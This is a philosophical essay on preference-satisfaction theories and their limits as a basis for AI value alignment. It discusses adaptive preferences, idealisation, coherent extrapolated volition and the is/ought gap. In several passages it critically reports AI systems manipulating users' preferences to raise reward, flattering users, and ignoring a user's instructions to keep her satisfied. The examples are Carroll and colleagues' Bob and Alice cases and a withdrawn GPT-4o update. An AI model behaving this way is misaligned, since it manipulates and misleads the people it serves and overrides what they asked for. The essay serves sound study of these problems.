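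A preference theorist could deny the third premise and say that Sen's man is doing well, but few people will find this easy to believe. Sen and Williams consider a compromise on which a thing is good for someone only if she has some desire for it, but the strength of her desire does not determine how good it is. They point out the odd consequence that freedom could be extremely valuable to a woman who wanted it only slightly, then become worthless to her as soon as she stopped wanting it at all.

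Elster draws a different conclusion from Sen's. He imagines a pre-industrial village whose inhabitants want nothing more than village life. Industry brings them better conditions, but their wants grow even faster. They would not go back, yet they are more frustrated than before. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say that the village should have stayed as it was. Elster disagrees because he thinks that a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of welfare. He therefore grants that the villagers have lost some welfare. His argument is a reason not to make satisfaction the only thing that matters when a society chooses its future, but it does not refute the preference theory of well-being. Challenging that theory requires arguing, like Sen, that the contented villager or beggar was badly off all along.

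### Whether the argument is insulting

Some philosophers reply that this line of argument is disrespectful. Comfortable academics tend to be the ones who decide which poor women have defective preferences, though everyone's preferences, including their own, are shaped by their past. A woman who values obedience to her husband, for example, may resent being told that she does so only because of how she grew up.

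The complaint is fair against anyone who treats adaptation as stupidity. Elster's account doesn't support that view, since he thinks people adapt to avoid constant frustration. We can also doubt that a preference shows what someone is entitled to without doubting their judgement. If a disabled man is content to stay at home because no bus will take his wheelchair, the city can decide, without calling him irrational, that his contentment doesn't excuse it from buying better buses.

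The feminist philosopher Serene Khader has tried to build this respect into policy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she thinks public institutions should intervene where oppression has shaped people's preferences, but should do so by deliberating with them and without denying their agency. In the Brazilian case, one could pay the family enough to replace the boy's wages, open a school and see what they choose. This takes their present ranking seriously while testing it. But it does not answer the philosophical objection, because anyone who thinks the test is needed already suspects that the boy's present preference may not show what is good for him.

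### When a machine can change the preferences

In Elster's examples nobody plans the adaptation, but Parfit imagined someone who deliberately creates a desire in order to satisfy it. This person offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. He will supply the drug for the rest of your life, so he will promptly satisfy that desire every day. If a life goes better the more desires are satisfied in it, his offer would make your life much better.

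Heathwood defends the theory here. He thinks that if you badly want the injection, know you are getting it and go on wanting it while it happens, you would be enjoying it. The supposed addiction would then be no worse than a daily coffee. In another example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. You would never see your family again, but the new life would satisfy many more of your desires than the old one. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for you, though he says he would turn it down and that doing so does not seem irrational.

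This position is consistent. But if a defender of the theory would refuse the life that satisfies more preferences, a machine should not be designed to push people into such lives merely because the total is higher.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a machine could end up doing this without anyone intending it. Russell is one of the paper's authors. Standard methods train a system to maximise a fixed reward function, R. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's current state of mind, θ, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The system's actions can change θ. If each step earns whatever reward the person would give it at the time, the system maximises

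Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where θₜ is her state of mind at step t, aₜ is the system's action, and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the states of the world before and after it.

Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. Over ten steps, his scores total −100 + (9 × 100) = 800. They show that whenever there are more than two steps, the policy that maximises this total is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories. They argue that the click-maximising algorithms Russell worried about have much the same objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

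The obvious remedy, judging everything by the preferences Bob started with, protects him if he starts out sensible. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system should, by the same rule, keep him one. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he might have come to question them. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings.

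These toy models use invented scores, so they do not show how often real systems behave like this. They do show that the problem is not a shortage of data, because the example specifies every preference Bob could have. The same scores could also describe a welcome change, such as a beginner's dislike of practising the piano (−100) turning into a later love of it (+100). The scores do not record that learning the piano is good for her while conspiracy theories are bad for Bob.

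Harsanyi hoped to avoid difficulties about changing desires by using only a person's present preferences. This helps in judging how Bob is doing now, but not in deciding whether he will be converted, because he will oppose the conversion if he is not converted and approve of it if he is.

It seems impossible for machines to leave people's preferences alone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in psychology and economics which suggests that people form many of their preferences in the course of choosing. For example, people tend to value an option more after they have chosen it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical. An assistant that decides what to show first, and how to describe it, will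 therefore have some influence on what its user wants. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers govern this influence so that changes in people's values are ones they endorse on reflection and do not come from manipulation. That aim is sensible, but it means no longer treating preference satisfaction as the measure of success.

### Flattery

Flattery is the most familiar way for a machine to please people without helping them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

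A preference theorist can explain what is wrong with simple flattery. A woman who shows a chatbot her poems wants them to be good, and praise doesn't make them good. She may give the response a thumbs-up, but that only shows that she liked it. Her preference about her poetry is still unsatisfied, and she would be annoyed to learn that the praise was false. The mistake is to measure her preferences by her ratings.

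The answer fails if the flattery changes what she wants. After a year of praise she may no longer care whether the poems are any good and may come back only for the compliments. The chatbot can then satisfy her preference in full. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar change in a woman called Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than nagging. It ignores her original instructions and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instructions.

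### Preferences as evidence

Preference theories of well-being still have defenders. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* answers a range of objections from economists and philosophers. A more modest position keeps the claim that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them, but drops the claim that well-being consists in satisfying those preferences.

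Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces the use of preferences in AI to welfare economics, which treats satisfied preferences as a stand-in for welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that economists can do this even though welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, as long as preferences are good evidence of what benefits people. They say preferences are good evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

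These conditions explain the hard cases better than a list of exceptions would. Ron is a poor judge of pneumonia drugs, so his doctor can learn little from his choice of drug B about what would help him. The soldier is not thinking of his own interests, and neither is Parfit when he hopes the stranger will recover. Sen's contented man has lost the habit of judging his life against anything better, and Alice's assistant has soothed away the worries that would have helped her judge her diet. The conditions often hold well enough in ordinary circumstances, and then an official has good reason to defer to what people want, since they usually know more about their own lives than the official does.

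Preferences can be evidence of a person's well-being even without an agreed theory of what well-being is. People can recognise that hunger and loneliness are bad for someone without a theory that explains why, much as they could recognise a fever before anyone understood infection. But they need some idea of what is good for a person that does not simply repeat her preferences, and a machine that uses preferences as evidence would need one too.

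## Whether idealised preferences escape the objections

A preference theorist can answer many of these cases as Harsanyi did, by counting only what people would prefer if they were informed, rational and reflective. This works easily for mistakes about means, such as Ron's choice of drug. It is harder to correct what people want for its own sake without assuming which things are worth wanting.

Some correction of this kind seems necessary. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, considers the view that an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view, nobody could be mistaken about right and wrong, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection pointless. A theory on which whatever you now want is good for you likewise leaves no room for mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high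 school sweetheart, although the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to.

Philosophers who idealise preferences usually claim that a thing is good for someone because her informed self would want it.

### Versions of the repair

Sobel traces the idea to Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being. Later philosophers disagreed about what the acquaintance should involve.

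In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. The desires that survive this process are her rational ones. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his aversion. Sen's contented man might likewise lose his resignation once he had clearly pictured having a home and enough to eat.

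In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser, holding that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself, because the two have different needs. For example, if a woman is lost, her fully informed self would not need a map but would want her to have one.

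In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis says that to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes does not value them. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

Ideal-observer theories apply the same method to right and wrong. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is consistent, dispassionate and impartial. Impartiality is an important addition, because Brandt's, Railton's and Lewis's conditions do not make a person impartial.

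In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith collects cases that show how much people expect idealisation to do. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows the money could save several lives and would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and keeps paying to swap her holiday tickets. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer, and wishes she didn't.

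Only Alfred's case is much like Ron's, because Alfred has a fact wrong and so fails to get what he wants. The others have conflicting attitudes, and knowing the facts does not settle which should give way. Idealising Denny's preferences means favouring what he feels when he pictures the lives over what he feels in the piano shop. That may well be the right choice, but making it requires more than information.

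### Extrapolating humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He distrusted programmers who thought they could write down the correct moral principles for it, and proposed that the machine itself discover what goals people would want on reflection. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later report with the same main title, presents the proposal as an alternative to programming in any particular moral theory.

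Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be.

The last of these conditions applies to much more than diamonds. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The machine examines his mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

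Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go badly. It has "spread" if it could come out in several ways, "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" if the result would be hard to explain to the person as he is now. He proposes that the machine act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree, and that it need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the results are too chaotic, he thinks a system early in its development should stop and call a programmer rather than guess.

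Eliezer Yudkowsky revised coherent extrapolated volition while he was still writing it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that he considered it obsolete almost immediately, because he had confused a permanent set of rules to live under with a first procedure for asking people what they would want instead. He kept the procedure, which could rewrite or replace itself, so the programmers would not have to get everything right at the start.

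### Enoch's dilemma

The philosopher David Enoch asked why, if value depends on what people want, it should matter what they would want under better conditions. His question applies to all these proposals.

There is usually an obvious reason to improve the conditions under which we measure something. *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) gives the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, you would rather consult a watch with a charged battery, because it is better at tracking a time that does not depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter, because whatever the watch showed would be correct.

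A theorist who idealises preferences therefore faces a dilemma. If ideal conditions matter because they help people detect what is good, then what is good does not depend on their preferences. If not, the theorist needs another reason for choosing those conditions. She might say that they yield more plausible verdicts than actual preferences do, but Enoch thinks this is not enough. Many theories could be adjusted to yield plausible verdicts, and the adjustment would not explain why those verdicts are true.

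Sobel replies that a better reason comes from the preference theory itself. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tastes them. These precautions help ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to whatever she tasted before it, and they don't assume that any flavour is the correct one to like. In the same way, Sobel argues, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is, so the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage that isn't available to her.

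This seems the natural reply for a preference theorist, and it answers the charge that she has no reason to idealise at all. In a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch repeats his complaint that such theorists privilege some of people's responses over others. Sobel's reason answers only part of that complaint. It supports giving people accurate information, but most idealisers also want them to be calm, coherent or empathetic. A man might picture an act of revenge with perfect accuracy both when he is angry and when he is calm, but want it only when he is angry. Accuracy doesn't settle whether that desire should count.

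The philosopher Marko Jurjako argues against the first half of the dilemma with an analogy. In *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view* (2024), he considers the theory that being red is tending to look red to normal viewers in normal light. A red car does not look red at night under sodium street lamps, so a careful person waits for daylight before judging its colour. She is trying to detect something and could get it wrong, even though, on this theory, the colour consists in how the car looks to people like her. Similarly, whether a joke is funny depends on people's amusement, but if a politician's quip amuses you only because you misheard the heckler, you would be wrong to think it funny.

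Jurjako is right to reject Enoch's inference. Even if people idealise in order to detect something, what they detect may still depend on their responses, as the colour theory shows. However, the analogy works because people already know which light counts as normal. Jurjako suggests that daylight has this status because human colour vision evolved to recognise things by day. He also concedes that people's reasons vary more than their perceptions of colour, since reasons depend on desires and styles of reasoning as well as on eyesight. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, adds that a moral response is not like seeing a colour, because a responsible person appreciates reasons in the light of many moral considerations. If so, the idealiser has to say which way of weighing those considerations is the equivalent of daylight.

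Enoch thinks that ordinary moral argument presupposes values that do not depend on anyone's responses. He compares idealisers to someone who denies that God exists but says that an act is religiously required if an ideal prophet would sense that it is. Believers consult prophets because they think prophets have access to God's commands, so without God it is unclear why a prophet's feelings should matter. Jurjako doubts the comparison, citing surveys in which people treat some moral questions as objective and others as matters of opinion. Enoch himself grants that his argument does not refute a theorist who openly proposes to revise what people mean by "good", and Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all took that approach. Such a theorist escapes the charge of inconsistency but still has to choose her ideal conditions.

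### Different routes, different selves

The choice between kinds of reflection would matter less if every sensible kind led a person to the same preferences. Carlsmith thinks they may not, even though he describes idealisation as something like his best guess about the nature of value.

He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular part of its memory. The programmers could make the robot as well informed as they liked, then check that part of its memory to confirm that its goal had stayed the same. People have no separate record of their goals, because their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to produce a coherent set of values from this tangle, so it cannot use the finished values to check which changes along the way were improvements.

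Suppose a man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. He now regards the novel as brainwashing, but after reading it he would see it as insightful. If his ideal self must have full information, it has presumably read the novel. But the order in which it reads things may also matter, because someone who has already spent years reading the Stoics may respond to the novel differently. Carlsmith compares this to ordinary life, in which a person meets a woman who loves Seneca, moves to Delaware with her, falls in with libertarians and ends up with values he would not otherwise have had.

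Connie Rosati, David Velleman, Don Loeb and Sobel had earlier doubted whether anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. Sobel recalls his example of a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anyone, which is impossible after the first. The same is true of religious conversion or having a child. These experiences change the person who is meant to compare them, so her ideal self's verdict could depend on the order in which it has them.

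One way to single out one route is to use a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as full information, but the altruist and the egoist in the example may be equally well informed. Another is to let each person choose. According to Sobel, Rosati suggested something like this when she appealed to the conditions that people themselves find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. This fits the spirit of the theory, since the person isn't held to a stranger's idea of good thinking. But people can be torn about how to reflect, and they can choose badly. For example, a member of a closed sect might trust only a form of reflection that never exposes her to outsiders.

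It is circular to rule out that form of reflection on the grounds that she would not choose it if she were better informed. This uses her idealised attitudes to decide how to idealise her, which is like defining the best voting system as the one that the best voting system would elect. Requiring her ideal self to approve of the process that produced it does not help either, because a person who had been brainwashed thoroughly enough would approve of the brainwashing.

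None of this proves that the routes diverge far. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to maximising helium, and he allows that it may be reasonable to defer to them where most of them agree. Vagueness is also common and often harmless. Some people are plainly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. The idealiser can therefore claim that something is better for a person when all the reasonable routes favour it, and accept that there is no answer when the routes disagree. This position is respectable, but it gives up on a complete ranking for a machine to maximise, and it depends on which routes count as reasonable.

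### The coherent bigot

Many people who want to keep another race out of their town hold false beliefs, such as that the newcomers are mostly criminals. Their hostility might fade if they learned the facts or got to know their neighbours, so idealisation deals well with them. It also deals with Harriet and Fred, who would rather be free of their own malice.

A bigot might know the crime figures, have imagined in detail what it is like for a family to be driven out, and still want the newcomers gone. His preferences might also be consistent, and he might have no wish to lose his dislike. His desire would then survive Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. Railton's informed adviser, who would share the dislike, would tell him to act on it, and on Lewis's theory he would value the newcomers' exclusion because he is glad to desire it. Nobody knows how many real bigots would turn out like this, but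 a theory of what makes things right has to cover the ones who would.

One response is to deny that the bigot is as coherent as he seems. Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily inconsistent, which would mean that the bigot is making a mistake by his own standards. Sobel (2016) tries to show in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* where her argument can be resisted. Jurjako, who defends idealisation, says in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026) that he does not assume rationality would bring everyone to the same judgements whatever they started out wanting. And if Markovits did succeed, it would be through a moral argument about what people are committed to valuing in one another, and no record of the bigot's preferences contains that argument.

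A second response is to require more of the ideal self. Firth's observer is impartial, so it would not share the man's hostility. Requiring empathy might also work, if empathy means caring about other people's suffering as well as imagining it. But a theorist who adds impartiality because it excludes bigots is relying on her own judgement that bigotry is wrong. The bigot can ask why his ideal self should be impartial when he has no wish to be. There may be a good answer, such as that his neighbours matter as much as he does, but that is a moral claim, and it would count against him whatever his ideal self preferred.

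The remaining option is to accept the result. Carlsmith regards similar cases, such as a perfectly coherent agent who wants to maximise suffering, as immediate implications of the view. The result may be tolerable in a theory of well-being, which implies only that the bigot's life goes better for him if he gets his way. He may still owe it to his neighbours to leave them alone. The result is much worse for a theory of right and wrong. Such a theory does better on the third test than a theory of actual preferences, because it gives grounds for criticising preferences that are misinformed or confused. But it gives no grounds for criticising this man's wish to drive the family out, because he has made no mistake that they could point to.

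### What a machine could contribute

A capable machine could still help someone who wanted to reflect. It could find the factual errors that mislead people like Alfred and Ron, or point out that Francene's preferences are circular. It might also predict how a person's views would change after a particular series of readings, arguments and experiences, then repeat the prediction with the series in a different order. If her opinion of eating meat came out the same every time, she would learn something about how firmly it is rooted in the other things she cares about. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that the machine could survey many starting procedures and see where they end up.

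Predictions like these become harder to trust as the reflection gets longer. Fred can check the machine's prediction that he wants box B by opening the box. Carlsmith imagines a harder case, in which a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that serve a purpose he cannot explain. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and his enlarged self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith has no obvious way to tell whether this self has seen something precious or has become alien to him. Yudkowsky's rule that distant selves should find it easier to forbid things than to demand them is a sensible precaution, but it still gives them some authority over people who cannot understand their reasons.

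Yudkowsky is also wary of letting people extrapolate one another's volition. He thinks a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition over that person's protests. He says different precautions apply to machines. But people would build the machine, and he acknowledges that its programmers must choose the starting point and that different starting points may lead to different results.

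A bigot's idealised preferences can depend heavily on the conditions chosen for idealising them. A machine might correctly predict that he would give up his prejudice after a year of living with the families he wants to exclude, but keep it after a year alone with the same facts. Someone would still have to decide which year should count, and the most natural reason for choosing the first is that it would teach him to treat his neighbours better.

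## How a moral judgement differs from a preference

Anyone who tells a bigot whose preferences are coherent that his neighbours matter as much as he does is making a moral judgement. A machine could record what everybody in a town preferred without recording whether it would be wrong to drive a family out.

Suppose Anna likes vanilla ice cream best and Ben likes chocolate. They don't contradict each other, because each is truthfully reporting their own taste, and neither has any reason to reconsider. Now suppose Anna thinks it would be wrong to drive the family out, and Ben thinks there would be nothing wrong with it. Most people would say that at least one of them is mistaken. Anna can also ask Ben for his reasons, and if he answers that this is simply how he feels, he hasn't given her any reason to think he is right.

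The two attitudes also differ in what happens when people change their minds. If Anna stops liking vanilla, there is not much point in buying it for her any more. If the whole town stopped minding the expulsion, most people would say it was still wrong and the town had grown callous.

Some preferences are closer to moral judgements than a taste in ice cream is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. The third is close to a moral judgement because it can be challenged with reasons and can be mistaken. However, all three produce the same ranking, so someone who sees only the ranking cannot tell which kind of preference produced it.

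Behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, as the woman who buys chocolate every evening showed. Spizzirri (2026) adds in *The Specification Trap* that the same choice may express a deep ethical commitment or a passing whim, and that no amount of further behavioural data would show whether she ought to have made it.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they get from one to the other. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* takes his idea to be that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words. Scholars dispute the interpretation of the passage, as Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning*, but the argument doesn't depend on what Hume meant. For preferences it goes as follows:

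1. A record of preferences, however complete and accurate, states only who ranks what above what.
2. Statements of that kind make no claim about what anyone ought to do.
3. No valid argument leads from premises that make no such claim to the conclusion that someone ought to do something.
4. Therefore no record of preferences entails, by itself, that anyone ought to do anything.

The second premise is compatible with the fact that many preferences are about moral matters. A Roman may want the lions released because he thinks the Christians deserve it. A record that he thinks so states a fact about him, and a historian can write it down without agreeing with him.

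The third premise has trivial exceptions. From "Anna prefers vanilla" it follows that either Anna prefers vanilla or everyone ought to stand on their heads. This inference is valid but useless, since it would stay valid with any other claim after the "or". The premise should therefore cover only arguments whose validity depends on the "ought".

Preferences can be relevant to ethics even though "he would prefer you to stop" doesn't entail that you ought to stop. "This will hurt him" doesn't entail it either. Both inferences need a moral premise, such as that one ought not to hurt people without good reason.

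A preference utilitarian can validly argue from what people prefer to what they ought to do if she adds the premise that people ought to do whatever satisfies preferences most. But that premise is her whole moral theory, and she can't support it by collecting more data on preferences.

Spizzirri considers a similar move in AI research, where a designer assumes that people have utility functions and uses their behaviour only to estimate them, as in the schemes that Russell favours. Spizzirri calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". It seems to combine the possibly false factual claim that a utility function describes reasonably well what a person wants with the normative commitment that a machine ought to maximise that function. A designer could accept the factual claim without the normative commitment, for instance by using the function only to predict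 what people will buy.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) complain in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that alignment researchers have worked on the "alignment" and neglected the "value". They contrast "mimetic" alignment, which copies the values people display, with "anchored" alignment, which ties a system to ethical principles, and ask which better avoids the "naturalistic fallacy". Their later paper, *Taking Principles Seriously*, defines this fallacy as any attempt to derive "ought" from "is", and proposes combining observation with principles from ethical reasoning.

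The name comes from G. E. Moore, who used it for a slightly different mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore held that nobody can analyse goodness in non-moral terms, and accused hedonists and evolutionary ethicists of trying to do so. His objection matters here because if "good" meant "what people prefer", a record of preferences would already be a record of what is good, without any need for a moral premise.

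Moore's main argument against such definitions is the open-question argument. Someone who knows that the crowd prefers the lions can still meaningfully ask whether releasing them would be good. If "good" meant "what the crowd prefers", her question would be as empty as asking whether the crowd prefers what it prefers.

The argument works against defining goodness as satisfied preferences, but not against every way of identifying the two. Water turned out to be H₂O, even though "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning and people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. A preference utilitarian may say that she has likewise made a discovery rather than proposed a definition. But chemists had experiments that split water into hydrogen and oxygen. She needs comparable support, and it will have to include moral arguments about cases like the Roman arena.

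### If morality rests on attitudes after all

Hume's argument is about which conclusions follow from which premises, so it leaves open whether morality depends on human attitudes in some deeper way. Hume thought that it did, and two groups of philosophers have developed that idea. A preferentist might hope that their work supports her view.

Constructivists hold that things are valuable because creatures value them. In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) says that for a thing to be valuable is for its value to follow from the point of view of a creature who already values things. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, say the core intuition is that people's practical commitments make normative claims true. Suppose a woman values her children's health and the nursery paint contains lead. Her own commitments give her a reason to strip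 the paint, even if she doesn't know about the lead or insists she has no such reason. Constructivists can therefore explain how people make mistakes about what they ought to do.

Kantian constructivists think that anyone who acts at all is thereby committed to certain values, which might include respect for other people. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street think that the values a person is committed to depend on what that person starts out valuing. Street also answers the argument about "is" and "ought". On her account, to value something is already to take oneself to have reasons, so the woman in the nursery doesn't begin from bare facts. If Street is right, an observer who knew all the woman's commitments, and everything relevant about the paint, could work out what she has reason to do.

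This concedes a lot to anyone who thinks that ethics is about human attitudes. But the attitudes Street means are judgements about reasons, and much of what a machine records involves no such judgement. A man who clicks on a video or reaches for a cigarette need not think he has any reason to. What follows from a commitment also depends on its content. The woman can reason from "my children's health matters" to stripping the paint, but an annotator's preference for one answer over another implies hardly anything about a third.

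On the Humean view, a person's commitments settle what that person has reason to do, whether the person is Anna or the coherent bigot. Even a perfect record of everyone's commitments would not establish the preference utilitarian's claim that we should add up everybody's preferences and maximise the total.

Expressivists think that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude towards it rather than describing it. In the crudest version, "Stealing is wrong" amounts to "Boo to stealing!" This makes it hard to see how Anna and Ben could contradict each other, since one can boo what the other cheers without contradiction, just as they can order different ice creams. Blackburn (2002), in *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, gives a better account, on which to moralise is to express attitudes and put pressure on plans, intentions and conduct. Anna's disapproval is directed at what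 Ben may do, and she cannot keep it while agreeing that he may steal, whereas her liking for vanilla puts no pressure on him.

Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism because he wants to keep the ordinary ways of talking about moral truth while explaining them in terms of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Stealing would remain wrong regardless of what anyone thought of it." Blackburn defends an expressivist's right to say this by treating such sentences as moral claims in their own right. Someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong only because people disapprove of it expresses a willingness to tolerate the kicking if people stop minding. Most people don't share that attitude, because they object to the dog's pain.

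This answer lets an expressivist reject the constitutive claim. A preference utilitarian holds that the crowd's preferences make it right to release the lions. An expressivist treats that as a moral claim to accept or reject, and she can reject it because of what the lions will do to the Christians. She does not first need to find a moral fact beyond human attitudes.

Expressivism weakens one objection to treating preference measurement as an account of ethics. If moral judgements are attitudes, a survey could record them as well as it records tastes, and designers might do better to collect people's disapproval than their likes. This leaves open whether pooling such judgements would work. But an anthropologist can report that a tribe disapproves of eating pork without disapproving of it herself. Similarly, a designer who reads the survey still has to decide which of the recorded attitudes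 to adopt.

### Where the attitudes came from

Street came to constructivism partly through a worry about evolution, and the worry applies to preferences too. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce this worry with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it either way.

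Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the fact that natural selection shaped what people value, favouring whatever helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Street sees no reason to think that knowing the moral truth would have helped with that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values matched a moral truth independent of those values.

This threatens the evidential claim, that preferences are signs of a good that exists independently of them, more than the constitutive claim, that preferences are what make things good. If selection would have produced the same preferences whatever was good, they are weak evidence of an independent good. The constitutive claim avoids this problem because it doesn't require preferences to match anything independent of them. Dale and Saad compare etiquette, where nobody worries that a different history would have produced different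 manners, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are.

Dale and Saad doubt that the second position, that morality depends on attitudes, is entirely safe. Evolution may have influenced belief in that position too, and attitudes may not survive reflection on their origins. In their example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. On a constructivist theory, the moral facts are those people would settle on after fully informed reflection. If learning how the belief evolved would lead people to drop it, then on that theory the evidence about evolution is evidence that the belief is false. A machine that followed people's preferences could face the same problem, since many people would prefer it to take such evidence into account.

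However, the argument doesn't favour moral judgements over preferences, because evolution shaped both. Philosophers also disagree sharply about whether the argument works, and some reject it because they think it would discredit too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad themselves suggest that arguments against all values at once are the least plausible kind.

More limited versions are more useful. Dale and Saad suggest that if beliefs about in-groups and out-groups are discredited, and prove to have thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, designers might have grounds for leaving those preferences out. But they also warn that a machine that learned to discard anything with tribal origins might also discard the importance of friends and family. Somebody has to judge which attachments should still count once their origins are explained. A bigot's dislike of newcomers and a mother's love for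 her son may both have evolved because they helped people pass on their genes, but only the dislike looks worse when we learn this.

### What "cruel" adds to "dispreferred"

Some moral words include part of the reason for a judgement. Philosophers call concepts such as good and right "thin" because they evaluate something without describing it in much detail. Thick concepts both evaluate and describe, and the examples in Vayrynen (2016), *Thick Ethical Concepts*, include kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and cruel. Someone who calls a remark cruel is criticising it and indicating why, namely that the speaker meant to hurt someone or was indifferent to hurting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe "preference" as an extremely thin concept because it contains only the idea that one option is better than another.

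Philippa Foot used thick concepts such as rudeness to argue against the gap between "is" and "ought". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) lists her argument among the main reasons for interest in thick concepts. If a man causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it seems to follow that he was rude, and "rude" is a criticism. Her opponents can reply that it is sometimes right to be rude. But even if Foot was correct, her argument would not help a preferentist, because her premises describe what the man did, and a ranking that puts his remark last contains no such description.

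The loss of the annotators' reasons matters most when a system meets a new case. Suppose a widower writes to a chatbot about his wife's death. One reply jokes about it and another offers condolences, and every annotator prefers the condolences because the joke is cruel. The record shows only which reply they preferred, which fits a rule against cruelty and a rule against jokes equally well. Then the widower asks for help with a funny eulogy, because his wife loved to laugh. A system that had learned the rule against jokes would write him something solemn. It might also allow a grave and courteous message telling him that he could have saved her, which is crueller than the joke.

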